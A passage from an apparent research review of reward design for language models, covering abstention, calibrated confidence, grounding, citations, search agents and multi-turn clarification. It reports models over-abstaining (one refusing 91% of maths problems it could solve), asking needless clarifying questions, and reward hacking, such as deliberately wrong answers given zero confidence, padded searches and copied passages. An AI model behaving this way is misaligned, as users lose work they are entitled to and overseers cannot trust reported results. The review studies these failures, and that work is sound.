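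In another experiment, Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining to −0.5 and +0.5, which moves the threshold to 25% and 75%. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, the model's abstentions on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. The researchers conclude that 0 is best because it gave the highest score for correct minus wrong answers, which counts an abstention as 0. But the right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each abstention were worth half a point to the user, the +0.5 version would score highest, by about two points.

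The researchers also tried to identify in advance which questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as unknown if none was correct, and rewarded abstention on those questions. This slightly worsened the results of the three-valued reward, from 25.6 to 23.2, and they suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. Supervised training on the same kind of labels generalised badly. The resulting model abstained on 91% of grade-school maths problems, although the original had solved 83% of them.

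### How much credit an abstention should get

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. On these scores alone, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $3p - 1$ points on average, so answering beats refusing only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. The reward also included a point for the correct format and up to one more for the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge source supported.

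After training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gave wrong answers to 57.7% of 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, down from 78.0%. Its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and its correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions. A model with so few correct answers should refuse nearly every question under this reward, but this one still answered 59% of them and got 97% of those wrong. It had learned to refuse more often but was poor at choosing which questions to refuse.

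Most of the improvement on SimpleQA came from the scores for answers and refusals. Without the check on the reasoning, errors still fell to 60.7%. When Ren and colleagues changed the refusal score to −1, which lowers the threshold for answering to zero, refusals rose early in training and then dropped back as the model learned to guess. The final model gave 78.7% wrong answers.

The binary retrieval-augmented reward gives one point for either an abstention or a correct answer. The threshold is then 1, so abstaining is better than answering unless the model is certain to be correct, in which case the two are equally good. In the earlier example, the starting model was right with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6 and abstained with probability 0.1. Strong optimisation pressure moves these probabilities towards 0.75, 0 and 0.25 respectively.

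This assumes that training can make the false answer less likely without affecting the correct one. On an obscure question, the model may be unable to distinguish the two, in which case training can only change how often it answers. Its answers are right a third of the time, so answering earns 1/3 on average and abstaining earns 1. The optimal policy then abstains 30% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Only the KL penalty keeps the model answering, because it holds the model close to its original behavior whether or not the answers are worth giving.

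### Rewards for stated confidence

Each of these rewards builds one attitude to risk into the model, but someone checking a drug dose needs a higher threshold than someone playing a quiz. If a model states how confident it is, users can set their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, with the reward

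$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Honesty about confidence therefore pays, and so does choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance earns 0.09 on average if the model says 30%, but −0.4 if it claims to be certain.

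The balance between the two terms matters because, with the squared term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the squared term counts double, a deliberately wrong answer beats an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Replacing the squared term with the logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, creates the same problem when $p$ is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues report that models also hack the reward selectively when trained on practical datasets, and that rewards designed to prevent this remain effective.

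They also connect these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Stating a confidence $c$ is like sitting many tests with different targets $t$ and answering only those with a target below $c$. If the test with target $t$ has weight $v(t)$, the total rewards for a correct and a wrong answer are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c v(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c v(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Tan and colleagues prove that rewards built this way never favour a deliberately wrong answer. Choosing $v(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Other weights penalise overconfidence more or less than underconfidence, and in the experiments the models tended to err in the direction that was penalised less.

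Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six tests on other subjects.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error |
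|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone produced a calibration error of 0.37, the same as that of a model with 63% accuracy that always claimed certainty. Adding the confidence term nearly removed the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The stated confidence was less good at separating individual right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On unfamiliar subjects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 0.21, so a user who set a 90% threshold could not rely on getting 90% accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by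 also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Doubt about parts of a long answer

Refusing outright works badly for long answers, because the user also loses the claims the model had right. When Luo and colleagues applied an abstention method to Qwen3-8B, its average VeriScore $F_1@K$ fell from 65.6 to 30.2. In their own method, calibration-aware generation, described earlier, the model labels its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable. For smaller models they added distillation from a larger one, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 69.1 to 70.6.

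The labels influence what the model writes. Answers became longer when the researchers switched unreliable labels to reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse. Overall, answers from the Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, although the score also rewards the number of supported claims.

Retrieved documents helped Qwen3-8B much more than learning what to leave out. On biographies, the labelling method raised its score from 39.9 to 49.7. Giving the original model retrieved documents raised the score to 84.4, and combining the two raised it to 86.5.

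## Rewards for keeping to supplied documents and citing sources

Suppose a user asks who the president of South Africa is according to a 2016 newspaper article. A fact-checker that searches the web may reward "Cyril Ramaphosa", which is true today but absent from the article, and penalise "Jacob Zuma", which the article supports. A model that has to keep to a document therefore needs a reward for groundedness itself.

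A model rewarded only for correct answers can still cite passages that don't support what it writes. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite them. When they rewarded both correctness and citations, the cited passages supported 78% of the model's sentences on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Rewarding correctness alone produced slightly longer answers with slightly more of the expected facts, but the cited passages supported only 50% of the sentences.

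### Entailment between the evidence and the answer

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first text is a passage and the second is an answer, these probabilities can serve as a reward.

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used such a reward to train models that diagnose heart disease from hospital records. For each patient, the model writes its reasoning and five ranked diagnoses. A whole record is too long for the NLI model, and the relevant sentence would get lost in it. The system therefore combines the patient's main complaint and history with one other section at a time, such as the physical examination or a scan report. Each combination $p$ gets the score

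$$\Delta(p) = P(\text{entails}) - P(\text{contradicts}),$$

and the grounding score $r_g$ is the $\Delta(p)$ furthest from zero. The full reward is

$$R = r_f + r_c + 2\cdot\frac{r_g+1}{2},$$

where $r_f$ is 1 for a correctly formatted response and $r_c$ is the share of diagnoses that match the recorded ones. Moving from full contradiction to full support adds two points, twice as much as getting every diagnosis right.

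Using only the most extreme score can hide conflicting evidence. If the examination supports the reasoning at +0.7 and the scan contradicts it at −0.6, the model receives 0.7, as if there had been no scan. The model can also score well by copying, because a passage entails its own sentences. Reasoning that only repeats the patient's symptoms can therefore get a high score without explaining the diagnosis, and the correctness term doesn't check whether the reasoning leads to the diagnosis.

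Tamo and colleagues trained on 3,700 intensive-care cases and tested on 1,000 others. In the table, F1 combines the precision and recall of the top three diagnoses. "Supported" means a grounding score above 0.5, and "contradicted" means one below −0.5.

| Model | F1 | Correct and supported | Correct but contradicted | Wrong and contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 → 54.5 | 31.8% → 61.6% | 6.2% → 3.4% | 11.6% → 2.4% |
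| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 → 53.9 | 27.4% → 55.3% | 11.5% → 7.2% | 17.7% → 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 → 46.8 | 35.1% → 42.4% | 8.9% → 6.6% | 13.4% → 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 → 49.3 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 14.3% → 10.3% | 14.4% → 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 → 54.9 | 39.1% → 44.4% | 13.7% → 11.4% | 8.5% → 7.0% |

The two Llama models improved far more than the Gemma models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gain in accuracy came from the format and correctness terms. Training with only those terms gave an F1 of 57.5, three points higher than training with the full reward, and raised average grounding (on a scale from −100 to 100) from 45.3 to 56.4. Adding the grounding term raised average grounding to 77.0.

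These figures come from the same NLI model that supplied the reward. When Tamo and colleagues repeated the test with a different NLI model, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by between 1 and 16 percentage points, compared with 5 to 30 in the table. The share of wrong and contradicted ones fell by less than two points for every model. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the second NLI model's lack of medical training. The policies may also have learned quirks of the first NLI model, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

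The researchers also tried DPO with preference pairs chosen only for grounding. It did much worse than EvidenceRL on Llama-3.2-3B, where 37.9% of its diagnoses were correct and supported. It did better than EvidenceRL on two of the three Gemma models, reaching 48.5% on the largest. Some of that advantage may come from imitation, since the preferred answers came from whichever model had grounded its answer best.

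On American bar exam questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were both correct and supported rose from 18.8% to 41.0%. Its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error for a test of fewer than 200 questions, so most of the change was in the reasoning behind the answers.

### Questions that only the document can answer

An ordinary answer key can also measure faithfulness if the document contradicts what the model already knows. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called CANOE, which starts from facts in the database Wikidata, such as that Super Mario comes from Japan. For some training questions, CANOE replaces the true answer with a similar false one, such as Italy, and GPT-4o writes a passage that supports it. A model that answers these questions from memory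 gets a reward of 0. The 10,000 training questions also include passages that state the true answer plainly, questions that require combining up to four facts, and sets of up to three passages in random order, only some of them relevant.

An early version of the training rewarded Llama-3-8B only for matching the expected answer exactly, so the model learned to reply with a few words copied from the passage, even when asked for a summary. The quality of its long answers, as scored by GPT-4o, fell from 64.3 to 23.5.

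CANOE therefore has the model write a long answer followed by a short one. The short answer earns a point for an exact match. To score the long answer, the system replaces the passage with it and asks the question again. The long answer earns a point if the model then gives the correct short answer. Correct formatting earns a third point. With this reward, the quality score rose to 79.7. The check on the long answer is still loose, since an answer passes if it contains the one expected fact, and the reward doesn't penalize invented details around that fact.

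Llama-3-8B's average score over 11 tasks rose from 57.4 to 73.6, above GPT-4o's 65.3 and DeepSeek-R1's 72.3. The gain was 22.6 points on FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions whose passages contradict common knowledge, but only 6.9 points on questions with real search results, which may not contain the answer. An automatic checker found no unsupported statements in 74.4% of the model's news summaries, up from 64.2%.

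The same training makes a model more likely to repeat false claims from a supplied document. Without a passage, the trained model answered factual questions about as well as before, so it still had its knowledge but followed the passage when the two disagreed. That suits a user who wants a contract summarised, but a user whose search has returned a fabricated page would be better served by a warning.

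### Rewards for citations

A citation reward has to check whether the cited sources support each sentence and whether each source is needed. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. Huang and colleagues used an NLI model to measure both. Their reward added 0.2 points for each supported sentence, each citation that helped support its sentence, and each expected fact included. It subtracted 0.2 for each unsupported sentence, unhelpful citation, and missing fact.

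Without the precision term, a model could cite all five passages after every sentence without losing points. With it, if only one passage supports the sentence, citing that passage alone earns 0.2 points for support and 0.2 for the useful citation, a total of 0.4. Citing all five earns the same 0.4 but loses 0.8 for the other four, for a total of −0.4. The reward is less effective against padding because it is summed over sentences, so each additional sentence with one good citation adds 0.4.

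Before this training, the Llama-2 model learned to write cited answers by imitating ChatGPT. The researchers then trained it on about 3,000 questions with two methods. In rejection sampling, the model wrote several candidates for each sentence in turn, kept the one with the highest reward, and then learned to imitate the resulting answer. In PPO, the researchers placed each reward on the last token of the sentence or citation it scored. The table shows results on ELI5.

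| Training | Expected facts included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of ChatGPT | 12.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| PPO | 11.6% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 11.7% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Rejection sampling, then PPO | 11.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| ChatGPT itself | 13.5% | 50.9% | 47.6% |

Rejection sampling improved the citations more than PPO did, and combining the two improved them most. However, the answers contained slightly fewer of the expected facts.

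Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the best model. In nearly two thirds of the citation errors they found, the model cited a relevant passage but distorted its content. In almost a third, it cited an irrelevant passage. When none of the retrieved passages helped, the model sometimes answered from memory and cited one of them anyway.

Checking for exact quotations doesn't require an NLI model. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) did this in Quote-Tuning, a method based on DPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and a fast lookup measures how much of each answer appears word for word in a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. Answers with more quoted text become the preferred ones. Quote-Tuning teaches a model to quote from memory, unlike GopherCite, which quoted from pages it retrieved. The lookup confirms only that the words exist in the collection, so a quotation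 can pass even if it is irrelevant or out of date.

A model can also invent a source. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, included a check for this when they trained an open model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Each search result has an ID, and the citation reward is

$$r_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,E.$$

Here $E$ is the share of cited IDs that match a real search result, and $\overline{F_1}$ is a score averaged over all claims. The score combines how fully the cited text supports the claim with whether that text is relevant. Claims that need no citation get the full score without one.

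A report that attaches a real but irrelevant source to every claim still earns 0.4. A bad citation lowers the reward less when most of the other claims are obvious statements that need no citation. If a report contains nine such claims and one that cites an irrelevant search result, its average claim score is 0.9, and it earns 0.94 because the source exists. If the source were invented, the report would earn 0.54. The existence check therefore discourages made-up references, but only the average claim score rewards choosing a relevant source.

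### Training models that search before answering

Huang and colleagues put the passages in the prompt, but a search-using model has to find its own. When the model writes a query between special markers, the training system pauses it, runs the search and adds the results to the text so far. The model then continues with more reasoning, another query or its final answer. DR Tulu can search the web, open pages and look up passages in scientific papers, making up to ten such calls per answer.

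All of this forms one training episode. Developers exclude the retrieved text from the update because the policy didn't generate it and doesn't need to learn to write web pages. They include the queries, which, unlike Sparrow's, share the final answer's advantage, so a query that leads to a good answer becomes more likely.

Early systems of this kind, such as Search-R1, were trained mainly on short questions with known answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that searches carelessly and then answers correctly from memory gets the same reward as one that finds the right page and reports it accurately. Such a reward also does not favour reliable sources over doubtful ones or require the model to cite its sources.

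Shao and colleagues found that none of the earlier open models they tested provided citations. Search-R1 averaged 14.9 points on four benchmarks of long, researched answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 36.5 when given search results but no special training. The reward alone can't explain this gap, because the underlying models differ and Search-R1 was not trained to write reports.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) keeps the short questions but rewards the steps that lead to the answer. It splits a question into simple statements about people, places or things that the model has to identify. The model gets credit for a statement only if it identifies those people, places or things and cites a web page that supports the statement. A final check tests whether the supported statements link up to the answer, so true, well-cited facts get no credit if they are irrelevant to it.

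DR Tulu was the first fully open model trained directly on long research questions. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, many of them written by GPT-5. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, with a rubric for each. When a language model wrote rubrics from memory, it tended to produce vague criteria, such as that an answer should discuss benchmarks. Only 22% of its criteria stated a specific fact, compared with 56% when it was given search results first.

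The rubrics also change during training. At each step, the rubric writer sees a group of the policy's answers and everything the policy found, then adds criteria that separate the better answers from the worse. Some criteria are negative, so if the model starts copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision, a new criterion can penalise that. The system drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

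Fine-tuning raised the average on the four benchmarks from 31.9 to 53.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial system, scored 64.9. On a benchmark of scientific questions that also grades citations, reinforcement learning raised the score from 72.3 to 88.3. The changing rubrics raised the average by up to two points over rubrics that stayed fixed after the initial search.

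The separate citation reward seems to have mattered less. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, with and without this reward, and the two performed about equally well. Their main run used it for only the first 650 steps. The model had already seen many cited answers during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that rubrics alone would teach a model to cite.

A small extra reward for searching is easy to game because it rises with the number of queries, up to three, regardless of what they find. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a later system, follows DR Tulu in combining all these signals, with weights of 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 each for format and citations, and 0.1 for searching. A well-formatted report with enough searches can therefore score 0.3 regardless of its content. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model can also satisfy an accurately graded rubric while its answers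 get worse overall.

### How well models keep to a document

The best-known test of groundedness is FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind. It has 1,719 examples, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), about half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Typical tasks are summarising a medical study or answering questions about a court ruling.

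*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. An answer with even one unsupported claim counts as inaccurate. The judges also disqualify answers that avoid the request. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this, but the answer gives no reasons.

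The table shows some of the scores from December 2025, along with scores on two related tests from the same suite. In one, models answer factual questions from memory, and in the other they can search the web.

| Model | Keeping to a document | Facts from memory | Facts with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
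| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

Being good at finding true answers doesn't seem to make a model good at keeping to a given text. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more factual questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from memory and with search, but was somewhat worse at keeping to a document. OpenAI's o3 was among the better models with search but came second to last of the 15 models on groundedness.

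The scores are less precise than they look, because the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which were grounded. Their figures imply that GPT-5 flagged 68% of the ungrounded answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 49%. GPT-5 also wrongly rejected 27% of the grounded answers, and Gemini rejected 17%. At those rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would average only about 78%, so the best models may be closer to the highest achievable score than 74% suggests. The judges' error rates probably vary between the models they score, which also makes small differences in rank unreliable.

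Scores from different years are hard to compare because the judges changed. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. The prompts have stayed the same, but the original version used three older judges, so the lower scores in 2025 don't show that models became less faithful to their documents.

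## Rewards for the outcome of a whole conversation

The rewards described so far score one answer to a request that already contains what the model needs, but many requests leave some of that out. A teacher might ask for a one-page text about how Jacob Zuma left office but not say whether the pupils are ten or seventeen. The model can guess their age and write the text, or ask the teacher.

### Why a guess can outscore a question

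Suppose 60% of the teachers who send this request teach older pupils. A text at the right level is worth 1 point to the teacher, and a text at the wrong level is worth 0. Writing for older pupils without asking earns 0.6 points on average. Asking first always leads to the right text, so it earns 0.9 points if we subtract 0.1 for the extra turn. But a judge who scores only the first reply might give a complete text 0.7 and a question only 0.2, because the question gives the teacher nothing to use yet.

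Under GRPO, the two ways of scoring lead to opposite updates. If the model samples three texts and one question, the judge's scores give the question an advantage of −1.73 and each text +0.58. Using the average scores for the whole conversation reverses the signs. Scoring whole conversations doesn't always favour asking, though. If 95% of the teachers taught older pupils, guessing would score 0.95 and asking would still score 0.9.

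In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary preference labels teach models to guess what the user means. Annotators compare possible next replies, so they can't see what a clarifying question would have led to. They propose double-turn preferences, in which an annotator answers each clarifying question and sees the model's next reply before choosing. The process is repeated with several annotators who understand the request differently, and the reply that satisfies the most annotators is preferred. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred, to discourage needless questions.

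Zhang and colleagues tested this on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, and used existing human answers to simulate the annotators. Across three base models, training on double-turn preferences gave F1 scores 4–5% higher than training on standard ones. F1 here compares the model's answers with those that different users expected. The models also became about 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. The method considers only one future exchange, which may be enough for an ambiguous question but not for a document that takes ten turns to write.

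### Earlier systems with a goal

Reinforcement learning for whole conversations is older than large language models. Task-oriented systems, which help users do things such as book a flight, need several turns to collect the details. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of simulated users back to early research on dialogue strategies, including a 1997 paper by Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) says that simulators of the 2000s followed an agenda of steps towards the user's goal, and that later neural ones were more flexible. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained negotiating agents by rewarding them for the value of the deal they reached. In such tasks, a program can check the booking or add up the value of the deal, but there is no such simple test of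 whether a system has helped someone write an essay.

### How CollabLLM looks ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, rewarded each reply for how the rest of the conversation was likely to go. They called this a multiturn-aware reward. To compute it, the model first writes a possible reply. GPT-4o-mini then plays the user, with a goal that the model can't see, and the two continue the conversation several times. The system scores each continued conversation and gives the reply the average:

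$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{E}\big[S-\min(\lambda n,\,1)+I\big].$$

The task score $S$ measures success, for example whether the final solution to a maths problem is correct. The second term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the $n$ tokens that the user has to read and write. The last term, $I$, is a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

For the teacher's request, conversations in which the model writes the text immediately might average 0.6 for the task plus 0.3 for interactivity, minus a token penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.4. Conversations that start with a question might average 0.9 plus 0.7, minus 0.4, for a total of 1.2. Interactivity accounts for half of the 0.8-point difference, so a model could also raise its reward by asking questions that don't improve the text.

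Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so a look-ahead window $w$ limits the number of further turns simulated. With $w = 0$, the system scores the conversation right after the reply. In tests on document writing, longer windows generally led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity. Wu and colleagues considered $w = 2$ a good compromise between these gains and the computation required.

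In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM asked about such choices first. A judge scoring only helpfulness rated the immediate code higher. The task score alone was zero for both replies, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward was calculated by looking two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher than the code.

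### What CollabLLM gained

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several algorithms and compared the trained models with the original, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. The document score is BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference article. The interactivity score is an average over the three tasks, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Maths problems solved | Interactivity |
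|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 37 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 47 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 57 |
| CollabLLM, DPO on stored conversations | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 60 |
| CollabLLM, DPO on new conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 68 |

PPO did best on documents and code, while DPO on new conversations did best on maths and interactivity. The paper's headline gains over the best baselines, 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity, are for this DPO version. Both figures are averages of relative gains, so a rise of four percentage points on maths counts as 32%. The interactivity gain would be about 44% if the maths comparison used the stronger baseline instead of the weaker one. Interactivity was also part of the training reward, so its rise shows that training worked as intended, but not that users were better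 served.

A study with 201 people tested this more directly. Each participant wrote a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the original model or the prompted model. CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It also reduced the time spent by 15.6% compared with the prompted model. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over," and a participant using CollabLLM also complained of having to repeat information.

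CollabLLM also produced needless clarifying questions outside its training tasks. When tested on questions about supplied passages, it responded with a clarifying question to 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it also did so for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Rewarding the information a question brings in

A more direct reward for good questions measures how much missing information they uncover. Pranav M R and colleagues did this with requests for images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model write a short request from the rest. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote a new description for an image generator. If $k$ details were missing, the reward was

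$$u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i,$$

where $\chi_i$ is 1 if a judge finds missing detail $i$ in the final description and 0 otherwise. An assistant that recovers eight of ten missing details earns 0.8. Its tone and the number of questions it asks don't affect the score.

Training in which Qwen3-8B could ask one question per missing detail raised the share of details it recovered on new images from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the gain came from better use of questions rather than better guesses.

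The model didn't learn when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the details than with a fixed number. Training had always used a set number of questions, so the reward had never depended on the decision to stop. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

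### Dividing the credit among turns

A reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which turns helped. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of dividing credit among turns in eight simulated tasks, including planning a trip, persuading someone and guessing what the user is thinking of. The system can reward individual turns in these tasks, but a useful question often gets no reward by itself.

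In the guessing game, for example, a model might ask three good questions and then guess correctly, earning turn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If another conversation in the same GRPO group scores 0, the group's mean score and standard deviation are both 0.5. Raw turn rewards then give each question an advantage of −1 and the guess +1, so training discourages the questions that made the guess possible. In practice, training with raw turn rewards soon collapsed. Ordinary GRPO avoids this by giving all four turns the same advantage of +1.

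Qian and colleagues also changed how they scored the whole conversation. Instead of simply adding up the turn rewards $r_t$, they discounted later ones:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a correct guess earns a reward of 0.9 on the second turn and 0.73 on the fourth. The higher reward for faster success also gives GRPO a training signal when every conversation in a group succeeds, since an undiscounted sum could give them all the same score.

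With equal credit for every turn, discounting raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.508 to 0.565 and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.466 to 0.527. Two methods that gave some turns more credit than others did no better, scoring 0.534 and 0.554 with the larger model. One rewarded turns according to how soon they led to points, which undervalues an early question that leads to points much later. The other gave every turn that earned no points the same moderate credit, whether the question was clever or irrelevant. GPT-4o scored 0.445 without this training.

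The simulated user can provide more detailed feedback. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator that writes private thoughts before each message. After the conversation, another model reads the thoughts and the user's next message, and writes a short note on how the assistant's reply could have been better. The system then calculates how likely each token of the original reply would have been if the assistant had seen the note. Training reinforces tokens more strongly if the note makes them more likely. Adding these notes to GRPO raised the average score on the UserRL tasks from 29.5 to 31.1.

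In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user privately rate each reply from 1 to 5, and used the ratings as rewards to train assistants. These assistants were about as good as those trained with a separate judge, with less than half the computation. The simulated user was trained on ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from conversation logs, which were a model's guesses at what users thought. Rating every turn can also bring back the original problem if the simulated user gives a clarifying question a low score because it isn't an answer.

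### How simulated users differ from people

All these rewards depend on what the simulated user does next. If the user answers every question patiently and completely, the rewards will understate the drawbacks of asking. If the user volunteers every detail at the start, training will do little to teach the model to ask. A simulated user who is easily pleased or misled may even teach the model to manipulate people.

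Most developers prompt a language model to play the user. These models have learned to be helpful and explicit, and the users they play tend to behave the same way. Phan and colleagues found that a customer-service agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4–84.4% of users played by three leading commercial models. Small pretrained models instead understated the agent's success with real users, lowering the rate by about 15 percentage points.

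Simulated customers show both kinds of error too. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often customers left their contact details after a conversation with a business. About 51% of real customers did so, compared with 5.8% to 79.7% of simulated customers, depending on which general-purpose model played them. Zhu and colleagues note that prompted simulators can also invent facts and drift from their goals.

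Tests with cooperative users can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, searched for simulated users who were difficult but had the same goal as ordinary ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an estimated 32% chance of completing a retail task four times in a row with ordinary simulated users, and a 10% chance with the difficult ones. The search was for the worst plausible users, so this result doesn't show how the assistant would do with typical ones.

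### When the simulator games its own reward

Developers can make simulators more realistic by training them on messages from real users, as Suh, Raj and colleagues did in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). These simulators sound more natural than prompted ones but often leave out part of the request they are supposed to make.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a user simulator, rewarding it for covering the user's request, sounding natural and ending the conversation at the right time. A simulator rewarded only for coverage could easily score well by putting the whole request into its first message. Even without such a reward, prompted models reveal 70–77% of the request in the first message, compared with 56% for real users.

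The reward for sounding natural came from a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. When the researchers kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. They also gave the simulator a less detailed version of the request than the coverage judge used, so it couldn't score well by paraphrasing its instructions.

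The table compares the resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, with earlier ones. A conversation counts as natural if at least one of three detectors rates it as more likely real than simulated. It counts as valid if it is natural, covers at least 80% of the request, ends properly and has no basic faults such as repeated messages.

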